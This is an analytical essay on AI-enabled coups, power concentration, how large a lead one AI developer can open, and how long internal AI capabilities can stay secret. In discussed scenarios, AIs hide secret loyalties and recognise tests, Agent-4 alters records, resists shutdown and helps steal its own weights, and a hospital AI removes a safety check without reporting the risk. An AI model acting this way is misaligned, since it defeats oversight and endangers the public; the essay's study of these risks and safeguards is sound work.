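Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He reasons that someone has to decide to do something outrageous before society has introduced safeguards, and that the plan then has to work. If each step has a 40% chance, the result is 16%. He wonders whether his estimate should be higher, because either a president or a company could attempt a coup. His figure covers both, but only in one country, so it can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's. There is no record of similar events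 from which to calculate either number. The estimates mainly show that people who have studied the subject don't consider such a coup a remote possibility.

### Whether a plotter could trust his own AI

Kastner's first two assumptions require that developers can set an AI's goals but nobody can check them, and he admits that the two are in tension. He suggests that the AI may recognise or sabotage tests, or that good tests may exist but the company may fail to use them.

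The second explanation removes most of the tension, because a chief executive could then run the good tests in private. Under the first, he knows as little as everyone else. Kastner's character isn't an expert, and he relies on Agent-3 for the plan, the work and the report that the plan has succeeded. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned and works for itself. If the chief executive had given his order in that version, he would probably have received the same report of success.

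One reader of the story asks whether it might be simpler to align a superintelligence with one person than with a complicated set of values. The AI Futures Project replies that aligning it with one person probably involves the hard part of the problem, which nobody has solved. A plotter who wants the AI to serve only their own goals would therefore probably still have to solve that part.

On the podcast AXRP, Filan hopes that uncertainty about an AI's loyalty will discourage people from using it to seize power. An AI that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive of an AI company from everyone else may also be able to hide its own goals from him. Even if he is 95% sure that the AI is loyal to him, he has a 5% chance of starting an AI takeover, and he already has a comfortable life to lose.

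Davidson isn't convinced, because an AI that has learned to pass other people's tests may still fail one it has never seen, and the company could keep its best tests for itself. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before an AI could manage this kind of deception by itself. A million AI researchers working together could prepare a system to pass its inspections, whereas a misaligned system would have to work out on its own what the tests were and when to act.

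This is a good answer for a company with a skilled team that is in on the secret. It is less useful to one man acting alone, who must either ask an AI to design the tests or tell experts what they are for. If he tells experts, he needs allies again, and any of them could report him.

Davidson also argues that an executive who has already accepted some risk in releasing an AI has little reason to think that training it to be loyal to him makes it more dangerous. Filan replies that a coup also requires putting the AI into the army sooner and more widely than the plotter otherwise would. Davidson agrees and finds some hope in this, since a company that fears misalignment may hold back, but he expects most companies to deploy their AI widely anyway.

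The difficulty of trusting the AI therefore deters, at most, a careful plotter. An overconfident one may go ahead, and if he is wrong about the AI, everyone else still suffers a coup, and the AI ends up in control. Davidson makes the same point about a president whose robot army only seems aligned. The president could use the army to seize power and later lose that power to it.

### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help create hidden loyalties. They want outside auditors to look for such loyalties, and security rules to apply to everyone, including the most senior executives. They also say that no single team should control the whole process of building an AI. In their view, companies should tell the government and legislators from all major parties what their internal systems can do, and give several independent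 groups access to those systems.

"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes that governments buy military AI from several developers and prevent any one person from commanding enough weapons for a coup. Davidson suggests on AXRP that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Weapons could have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on AI. The report also considers a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens.

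These proposals conflict with Aschenbrenner's plan for one national project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. Davidson thinks a carefully designed one could be safer than the situation in 2025, when little restrained the companies or the executive branch, but he would prefer several companies under strict regulation.

Kastner wants the company's internal AI to follow the same rules as its products, since the plot starts with a private AI that has no rules. He thinks a worried government could prevent this kind of takeover much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. In his story, ordinary security measures would have been enough in August 2027, but the company had neglected them because they slowed its work.

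Some of the rules would be difficult to write. AI researchers may have a good reason to create a secretly loyal model, such as testing detection methods, so a simple ban on such models would also stop useful work. An instruction to obey the law doesn't help when the law is unclear. Davidson and colleagues considered letting a committee interpret it, but if every AI deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup. Filan raises the opposite worry, that AI could enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and an army of strictly law-abiding robots would have stopped it.

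A powerful leader might also cancel the safeguards before seizing power. The authors reply that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need the consent of both sides to change. They also think some leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity.

### Concentration of power without a coup

These measures would only partly address a danger that Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, has since described. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded on 18 December 2025, she argues that a small elite could come to make all important decisions while elections continue as before. Some of its members might try to seize power, but two broader changes would help them.

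People can now sell their labour, and governments need the taxes they pay on it. If AI does all valuable work, governments can live on revenue from the AI industry and have less reason to care what citizens want. Hadshar compares this to autocracies that live on oil revenue. Rich people could also turn money into labour much faster than they can now. An employer has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, whereas the owner of an AI only has to pay for more computing power.

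AI could also make it harder for people to stay informed. The world may change so fast that journalists and judges need AI to decide what deserves their attention, and the AI they use may be biased. Companies and governments could deliberately use AI to confuse people. People who have lost their income and don't know what is happening would struggle to resist a power grab.

Qureshi objects that voters in a country like the United States would never give up rights that took decades to win, and Hadshar agrees. In the scenario she imagines, people still vote, but political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising better state payments. Most people are getting richer and see little reason to complain. A few oligarchs control foreign policy and investment.

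Hadshar considers the strongest objection to her view to be that almost everyone would lose influence in such a world, including many people who are now powerful, so it seems they should be able to unite against it. She answers that events may move too fast, that people may mistake a permanent change for ordinary corruption, and that a war or mass unemployment may distract them. Some of the present elite may also become so rich that they stop objecting.

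These reasons explain how resistance could fail without showing that it would. They also depend on AI replacing most human work, and Hadshar says she wouldn't expect extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its late-2025 level. Her account is harder to test than Kastner's story because it has no secret order for an investigator to find and no date by which a government must act.

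She is also less confident than the coup report about safeguards aimed at particular plotters. Checking an AI for secret loyalties might stop a chief executive but improve a president's chance of taking over, so the total risk might hardly change. She prefers measures that help against several dangers at once, such as public tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive branch, access to the best AI.

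## How large a lead one developer can open

Most of these scenarios depend on one developer being clearly ahead of the others, although OpenBrain's lead in "AI 2027" is only a few months. A lead of that length matters if AI speeds up research enough to fit years of progress into those months, even though it would be small in most industries.

### What two months are worth

Multiplying a lead in months by the AI R&D progress multiplier gives its size in months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 2, a developer two months ahead has made four months of progress that its rival hasn't. At 50, the value *AI 2027* gives for September 2027, a two-month lead equals 100 months of progress, or more than eight years.

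That figure covers only algorithmic progress, which makes up about half of AI progress in the scenario, so the 100 months equal about 50 months of ordinary progress overall. The scenario makes the same correction for June 2027, when a multiplier of 10 makes total progress only about five times faster.

Rivals speed up as well. In August 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over the previous two months, so it made as much algorithmic progress as a company without AI would make in 20 to 50 months. DeepCent could match that progress in two to five months. While the multipliers stay at 25 and 10, the gap grows every month by 15 months of ordinary progress.

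The leader's multiplier determines how much better its AI is, and the ratio between the two companies' multipliers determines how long it stays ahead. If both companies follow the same path two months apart, the gap stays at two months but covers more and more progress. A plot that needs one successful hacking attack depends mainly on how much better the leader's AI is. Kastner's chief executive needs more than a year, so his company also has to stay ahead for that long.

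### What makes the gap smaller

These figures are too high if research gets harder as it goes on. A multiplier of 50 in 2027 means progress 50 times as fast as people alone would make in 2027, when the easiest discoveries have already been made.

Lifland explains on AXRP that the original model behind the scenario's dates wrongly assumed that when AI doubles research speed, it also doubles the rate of progress, no matter how much researchers have already discovered. In his extreme example, AI that made research a million times faster would still achieve very little if algorithms were already close to perfect.

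The error can be large. Suppose people need two years to make AI ten times more efficient, roughly the pace Aschenbrenner describes. A developer with a multiplier of 50 does a little over eight years of human work in two months. If every tenfold gain takes two years of work, its AI becomes about 15,000 times more efficient. If the first gain takes two years, the next four and the one after that eight, its AI becomes only about 200 times more efficient, which is still a large lead.

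There may also be a limit to how efficient AI can become. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that after AI takes over AI research, software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches that limit. That equals 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at recent rates. If a developer kept up a multiplier of 50, it would reach the limit in about three to eight months, and its rivals could then start to catch up. The estimate comes from interviews about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the brain. In a comment on the paper, one author calls these limits "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should perhaps be much wider.

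Scarce computing power also holds the leader back. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster, but this makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. By June it uses just 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments. The company has more AI programmers than it can use because they have to wait for experiment results.

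If a research project takes eight days of programming and two days of running experiments, AI that programs 100 times faster would cut it from ten days to just over two. That is almost five times faster, and even instant programming could not speed it up by more than five times. In practice, a company with unlimited programming labour would also reorganise its research, for example by preparing better experiments. Lifland recalls that the AI Futures Project's newer model gives a speedup of about 15 times if programming labour becomes unlimited and everything else stays the same.

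### The case for a very large lead

A much larger speedup would require better research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and understand their results. Lifland's team defines it so that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same computing power. In June 2027, when AI does all of OpenBrain's programming, removing the human researchers would still slow its research by half, partly because AI has not yet matched the best people's taste.

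In the newer model, better AI has better research taste, which helps build even better AI. This process speeds up only if the pace of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency requires 100 times as much accumulated research as the previous one. The next gain takes about a tenth as long if the better AI does research 1,000 times as fast, but ten times as long if it does research only ten times as fast.

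If a rival stays two months behind the leader, the gap between their AIs' abilities grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows down.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect gains to come faster. They estimate how long people alone would take to get from one level of AI to the next, then shorten that time to account for help from AI. They start with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assume that computing power for training doesn't grow. The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.

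| Level of AI | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next level | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of no delay | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1 million) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
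| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. Because the multiplier rises during the work, the simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or less than four months. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the same step.

The later steps matter more for a decisive lead and are much less certain. The low estimate for the last step is 2.4 years without a multiplier, or less than four days with a multiplier of 250. The high estimate is a million years, which would still be five centuries with a multiplier of 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. The table shows that a very fast takeoff (the period between automated programming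 and superintelligence) is compatible with their assumptions, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

Forethought's estimates are more moderate. It gives a 60% probability that better software alone will compress more than three years of total AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% probability that it will compress more than ten. If progress were spread evenly over a year, a two-month lead would be worth six months in the three-year case and 20 months in the ten-year case. Both are well below the 50 months of overall progress that a multiplier of 50 implies. But progress would probably be uneven, so a lead could be worth more when progress is fastest. Davidson gives a 40% probability to three years of progress in the first four months, and at that pace a two-month lead would be worth 18 months.

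The length of the takeoff is a simpler way to compare these views. A two-month lead is a sixth of a one-year takeoff but only a sixtieth of a ten-year one, which also gives rivals much more time to hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or buy more chips. Lifland now expects the step from automated programming to superintelligence to take about two years, but gives roughly a one in five chance that it will take more than ten.

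### Criticism and revisions

Many sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to keep AI progress gradual, and slow factory construction and regulation to delay its effects on the economy. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, answers that better researchers can do more with the same chips, and that about half of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from algorithms. This shows that algorithms matter, but companies were also buying far more chips during those years, so it doesn't show that researchers could have found those algorithms without more computing power.

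The best-known technical critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. It doesn't cover the takeoff forecast, so it could be right about the date and still leave open how far a leader could pull ahead afterwards.

One of the two methods behind the date extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The forecasters gave a little over 40% of the weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 45 months in total, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years.

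According to titotal, the model's forecast barely depends on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15-minute tasks to 15-nanosecond tasks, the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. Such a forecast needs strong independent evidence for its curve, and titotal found none.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends the general shape of the curve. It argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend has to become faster than exponential at some point. It also argues that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so someone who can manage a project for 1,000 years probably needs to learn little more to manage one for 2,000. The response says the AI 2027 timelines gave this kind of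 curve too little weight. These arguments support faster-than-exponential growth in general, but they don't explain why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time or why the faster growth should start now.

They accepted other criticisms. A mistake in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research had made the date nine months too early. Their corrections, together with changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few changes of their own, moved the median date under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They paid both critics $500. They still think an imperfect model is better than intuition alone, and that people should plan for the possibility that AI advances quickly.

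The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, pushed full automation of programming back another three to five years compared with the earlier model. A major reason was that the team now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the programming. In the scenario, AI already multiplies OpenBrain's research speed by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 3 in January 2027, so the company starts to pull away while people still do much of the work. If partial automation helps less, rivals have more time to catch up before the fast period begins.

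On AXRP, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can outperform top experts at almost everything had moved from 2028 to 2030 since the scenario's publication, though Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median was 2035. He said that the most likely year had changed less than the median, and that he might move his dates forward again because of AI progress since the last official update.

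Lifland is more critical of the scenario's choice of a single leader. When the team started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting most of the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and says they could have foreseen it. OpenAI had been ahead mainly because it started using very large amounts of computing power before its competitors, and they could buy chips too. The scenario's own figures also support a closer race. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, while the other American companies have 50% between them.

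### When two rivals are a month behind

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Steven Veld retells *AI 2027* for the AI Futures Project with a much closer race. At the start of 2027, the American companies NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are one month behind OpenBrain. Veld keeps the original dates because he thinks the plot depends more on how fast AI takes off than on when.

Competition first makes it harder to keep good AI inside the company. Some executives want to give their engineers more time and save computing power for research. Others prevail by arguing that the company needs customers and investors to pay for its next data centres. By June, all three companies are selling AI that can do much of the work of software engineers. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain sells nothing better than Agent-1 until July.

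The public therefore sees the dangers earlier. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update its medicine-dispensing software. The AI removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the AI had identified the risk and not reported it. People protest in several states. Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Congress only starts asking questions in October, after a leak.

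OpenBrain's lead still grows, even though Elaris has more computing power. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text so that researchers can monitor it, which makes the AI less efficient. By August both rivals are falling further behind, and their chief executives are discussing a merger. A one-month lead can therefore widen if the leader accepts risks that a rival refuses.

The rivals matter most when OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge in October, and the President orders their best AI, Elara-3, and Agent-4 to test each other. In *AI 2027*, the investigators had only OpenBrain's older, weaker AI to help them. Elara-3 is close enough to Agent-4 in ability to become confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, although Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't reach a clear verdict, but the President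 decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

He gives up less by doing this than in the original story because another American company has an AI that is nearly as good. OpenBrain, which had led the race, is then forced to sell most of its computing power to Elaris and ends up with less power than its rival. But the country again has one dominant project under an Oversight Committee. The close race prevents OpenBrain from using its lead, but it doesn't prevent power from concentrating elsewhere.

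It also doesn't keep AI under control. Before the shutdown, Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later spreads copies around the world and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. After a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the AIs make a deal that gives China's AI half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter to manage for the United States and its allies.

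Veld argues that a close race gives companies less reason to slow down for safety, but also leads them to sell powerful AI earlier, which makes the public and the government more aware of it. More developers also mean more kinds of AI, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not. He gives racing little weight in this story because OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment and could hardly spend much less.

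The two stories differ in more than how close the rivals are, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of close rivals. Veld also lets Agent-4 resist being shut down, makes alignment slightly easier, gives AI more persuasive power and assumes the government reacts more competently. Under the original assumptions, Elaris might have failed to align its AI, and the government might have ignored the hospital deaths. Kokotajlo likes Veld's scenario but finds the sequence of crises and a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic.

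Lifland points out that government favor could also turn a small technical lead into a large political one. If the government prefers one company, uses its AI constantly and does what its chief executive wants, that company could probably crush competitors whose AI is nearly as good. Several companies can check each other only if the government doesn't choose a winner too early.

### What could measure an internal lead

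Public rankings compare only released models, so they can't show how far ahead a company is internally. Suppose two companies are level in a ranking, but one releases its models as soon as it has trained them and the other waits six months. If the second company's multiplier is 3, it could be 18 months of ordinary algorithmic progress ahead.

The top spot in a ranking can change hands often even when one developer has a large internal lead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after several competitors have matched its previous public model. A leader with better AI in reserve could do this repeatedly, and the ranking would show a series of narrow wins and losses. However, Lifland expects a close race to shorten the delay between internal use and release, so close competition is some evidence against a large hidden lead. That evidence is weaker if the companies would rather use their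 best AI for research than sell it.

Changes in the delay between training and release can also make progress look faster than it is. For example, titotal mentions a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the main part of its training, while xAI announced Grok 3 after about one month. If a company finishes two models a year apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart. Judged by release dates alone, the company would seem to be advancing twice as fast as it was.

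A better measurement would start with the multiplier, but measuring it directly would require some researchers to work without modern AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland and works at METR, says METR is still trying to measure the speedup but no longer really can, because nobody wants to give up AI. Lifland adds that AI has nearly outgrown METR's tasks and that harder tests are difficult to create.

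Research taste may be easier to test. Lifland knows of almost no public work on how quickly AI improves at it, even though his model depends heavily on the answer. He suggests asking AI to predict the results of experiments or propose research ideas. An outside group could give the same unpublished experiments to every leading company's best internal model in the same week and repeat the test every few months. If one company's AI matched in August what another's scored in June, it would be about two months behind on that skill.

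The group would also need each company's multiplier to work out how much progress those two months contained. A company could measure its own by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its latest AI, giving both the same computing power for experiments, and comparing how long they took. A two-month lead would be strong evidence against the scenarios in which one developer leaves everyone behind if the leader's multiplier stayed near 2. If it rose towards 25 while the rivals' stayed near 10, the gap would be growing as *AI 2027* describes, whatever the public rankings showed.

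## How long an internal lead can stay secret

A developer's internal models can be far ahead of its products without the developer deceiving anyone, because outsiders see only the models on sale. But the plotters in these scenarios also need a particular party, such as a competitor, a president or a safety team, to stay ignorant until it is too late to interfere.

| Story | Secret | Audience kept ignorant | Duration |
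|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | The AI itself | Everyone outside the team | Years, to the end of the story |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-2's abilities | Most of the US security establishment | About a month (January to February 2027) |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-2's abilities | The public, which then gets a weaker version of its successor | About six months (January to July) |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-3's abilities | Britain and other close intelligence allies | About five months (March to August) |
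| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 and the signs that it is misaligned | Congress and the public | About a month (September to October) |
| The chief executive's takeover | The AI's loyalty | Everyone except the chief executive | Indefinitely, from August 2027 |

In *AI 2027*, the secret about Agent-4 lasts one month, compared with six for the one about Agent-2, even though OpenBrain's security has become much stricter in between. The safety team comes to believe that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower passes the team's memo to a newspaper. People find it harder to keep a secret that frightens them. A month can still be long enough to matter, because at its September speed OpenBrain makes more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

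### A capability, an incident and an intention

A capability is hard to hide from staff who use the AI every day and testers who record what it can do. The secret also loses its value once a competitor builds something as good. In July 2027, OpenBrain's rivals release models close to the coder it had in January, so OpenBrain then gains little by keeping that coder secret.

An incident such as a theft or a break-in happens at a particular time, and people outside the company often hold some of the evidence. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hackers copy Agent-2 in less than two hours by making about 25 servers each send out roughly 4% of its weights. OpenBrain's leaders report the theft to the White House, but even if they had kept it secret, the thieves would have known about it.

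Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, describes a real incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was under way, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Once those organisations knew, Anthropic could no longer decide alone whether anyone else would hear about the attack.

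An intention can be known to only one person. In Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project, everyone knows that OpenBrain has the best AI, but only the chief executive knows whom it serves. To get a few employees to give him access to the company's systems, he tells them he is secretly investigating insider threats. The request sounds reasonable because OpenBrain has just discovered Chinese spies. The employees could tell a journalist what they did, but they don't know why it matters.

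The story also mentions that the chief executive could change the internal copy of the Spec so that conflicts between its rules resolve in his favour, while the public sees a summary that omits this. This would leave more evidence than a loyalty that exists only in the AI's weights, because somebody could leak the full document.

These differences affect what a disclosure law could achieve. If companies had to report what their internal systems can do, the Omega Team would have to break the law from its first day, and OpenBrain would lose several months of secrecy. Kastner's chief executive could report Agent-4's abilities accurately every week without endangering his plan.

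### What ends secrecy and what prolongs it

The chance of keeping a lead secret depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any month, independently of the others. If 250 people know, as with Agent-2, the secret has about a 22% chance of lasting six months. If only 25 people know, the chance is about 86%. Real employees influence one another and do not all run the same risk, but the example shows why a company would divide its staff into silos and tell each group only what it needs to know.

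Automation further reduces the number of people who could reveal a lead. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) points out that a company with AGI could do its research with fewer people than Google needed for Dragonfly and Maven, two secret projects that later became public. Stix and colleagues note that human engineers normally review the code AI writes inside companies today, but they expect AI to eventually write code too fast for humans to review. That would remove another group of potential witnesses.

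A smaller staff gives little protection against spies, who may need only one employee's password. It also does not stop employees from talking. OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to explain in conversation.

Spies who discover a developer's lead report it only to their own government, so the public may still not know about it. In AI 2027, China learns about Agent-2 before most American officials do, but it has no reason to tell American voters. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid the work from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

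Suppliers can see how big a project is but not how capable its AI is. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's peak power demand in 2026 at 6 gigawatts, out of the 33 gigawatts that AI uses in the United States. OpenBrain could not hide data centres of that size from the power companies, but its electricity bill would look much the same whether the chips were running Agent-1 for customers or training Agent-2.

Security rules that keep foreign agents out also make it dangerous for staff to talk to journalists. They stop teams from sharing information, so those teams are less likely to notice a plot. At OpenBrain, the chief executive's excuse works because employees are used to secret investigations.

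Narrow definitions can also prolong secrecy. For example, a narrow definition of deployment keeps Britain from learning about Agent-3. Some of the laws and bills that Stix and colleagues examined avoid this problem by explicitly including internal use. Company policies can also leave room for discretion. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a risk report to cover every public model, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

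### Selling a capability gives it away

If a company sells its best AI, every customer, including its competitors, can find out how good it is. Keeping the AI secret means giving up that income while still paying for chips. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 and takes in $35 billion in revenue, so it would need $5 billion from investors to cover computing alone. If it stopped selling AI altogether, it would need the full $40 billion, and investors would want to know what they were funding.

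The Omega Team avoids this problem by selling only what its AI, Prometheus, makes and never the AI itself. According to Nautilus, the team gives up computer games partly because a skilled player might take the program apart, find the simulated computer that confines Prometheus's code and start investigating. The team's technology companies also stay private. They say shareholders would object to their spending on community projects, but staying private also means they don't have to publish accounts as a listed company would.

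In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells older or weaker models and keeps its best one internal. This works only while the models it sells are competitive. When rivals come close, it has to release something better, such as Agent-3-mini, which outperforms their models without revealing what Agent-3 can do. A large lead makes secrecy easier. A company that is only slightly ahead has no weaker model that would still win customers, so it must sell its best model or lose them.

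In Kastner's scenario, the trade-off disappears for the chief executive once Agent-5 has no serious competitors. He is hiding the AI's loyalty, not its ability, so every sale puts a system loyal to him in another office or ministry. Each customer could also expose the plot by testing the system, but Agent-5 can recognise the tests and hide its loyalty.

A developer could also rely on outside funding instead of customers. Aschenbrenner's Project would run on public money, and private investors might support a company they trusted in the same way. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which was founded on the plan that its first product will be a safe superintelligence. They think it very likely that the company will keep all its earlier systems to itself. Such a company would have announced its purpose from the start, but outsiders would have no products from which to judge its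 progress.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AI in secret

Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that the public typically learned of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected companies to extend that delay as they approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. He did not think they would keep the secret from the President, even with the worst intentions, because a White House that first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor, and could help discredit them.

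Kokotajlo objects to secrecy mainly because too few people would check the AI. He expects a few dozen people to be responsible for making it trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings matter. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak. He predicts arguments about AI with stakes as high as those before the first atomic test, when physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, but with less calculation and more guesswork. For instance, the group might have to decide whether to spend heavily on rebuilding a powerful system so that people could follow its thoughts, without knowing whether the new design would work.

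He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If they were right, they would have more power than anyone has had before. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse that power. For example, they might fear a trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out whatever the American public knows.

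Kokotajlo proposes that companies disclose what their AI can do and how they control it, without publishing the weights. Once an AI reached a certain score, its developer would have to publish the results of its best internal system. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. The company would publish a safety case (a written argument that its AI does not endanger the public), which employees could criticise without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would go into examining the AI, though the same few people would still make the decisions.

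He concedes that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate the harm. His Soviet example does not answer every version of the objection, because another American developer probably has much worse spies than Stalin had and so might learn a lot from a competitor's published results. Fermi's graphite measurement shows how useful one fact can be to a rival project. But that fact was about how to build something, whereas a rival would mostly learn from a test score what somebody else has built. Openness about abilities should therefore harm a developer less than openness about methods, though ten thousand researchers with access might work out some of the methods too.

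A reader's comment on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether a secret intelligence explosion is likely. It would seem to require a sudden jump in ability, and the commenter expects steadier progress and a lot of competition. Companies could still keep secrets if progress were steady, but each secret would hide a smaller advance. Kokotajlo says he would also be wrong if an AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers to reach AGI, because its developer could not train it in private. He did not expect this to be necessary if AGI came within a few years.

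### The security case, and Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest reason for a company to withhold an AI is that criminals could use it too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) gave this reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. An attacker with the same model could have found these flaws before anyone repaired them.

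Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It described flaws publicly only after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the description is published. Anthropic could therefore keep these flaws secret in April and still prove later that it had known about them.

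By then, the public already knew that the model existed. The dates show how the secret ended.

| Secret | Start | Outsiders find out | Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's abilities | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | 26 March, from leaked drafts | Briefly on 26 March, in detail on 7 April |
| The exposed drafts | Unknown | By 26 March | 26 March |
| Software flaws found by Mythos | In the weeks before 7 April | Maintainers first | From 7 April, after each repair |

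Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the date when staff could first use an early version of the model. Thirty days later, two security researchers had found a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone online could open. Nolan reports that the company's publishing software made new files public by default. Anthropic closed public access to the files when Fortune alerted it, blamed human error, and confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model with selected customers.

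The planned announcement followed 12 days later, six weeks after internal use began. That is half the shortest delay Kokotajlo guessed, although the two are not quite comparable because he counts from when a capability first exists. Other delays have been longer. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI finished its speech generator, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024.

The leak is weak evidence that a company cannot keep a model secret when it wants to. The files that ended the secret early existed because Anthropic wanted to sell Mythos and was preparing to announce it. They also described a retreat in the English countryside where the heads of European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. A developer that never meant to sell its AI would not write press announcements or invite customers to see it.

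Unlike Agent-2, Mythos was also shared with other companies while it was still secret. Many of Anthropic's partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement, and the partners include Google, which develops competing models. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials but did not say when the discussions began, so the time it took to tell them cannot be compared with OpenBrain's month.

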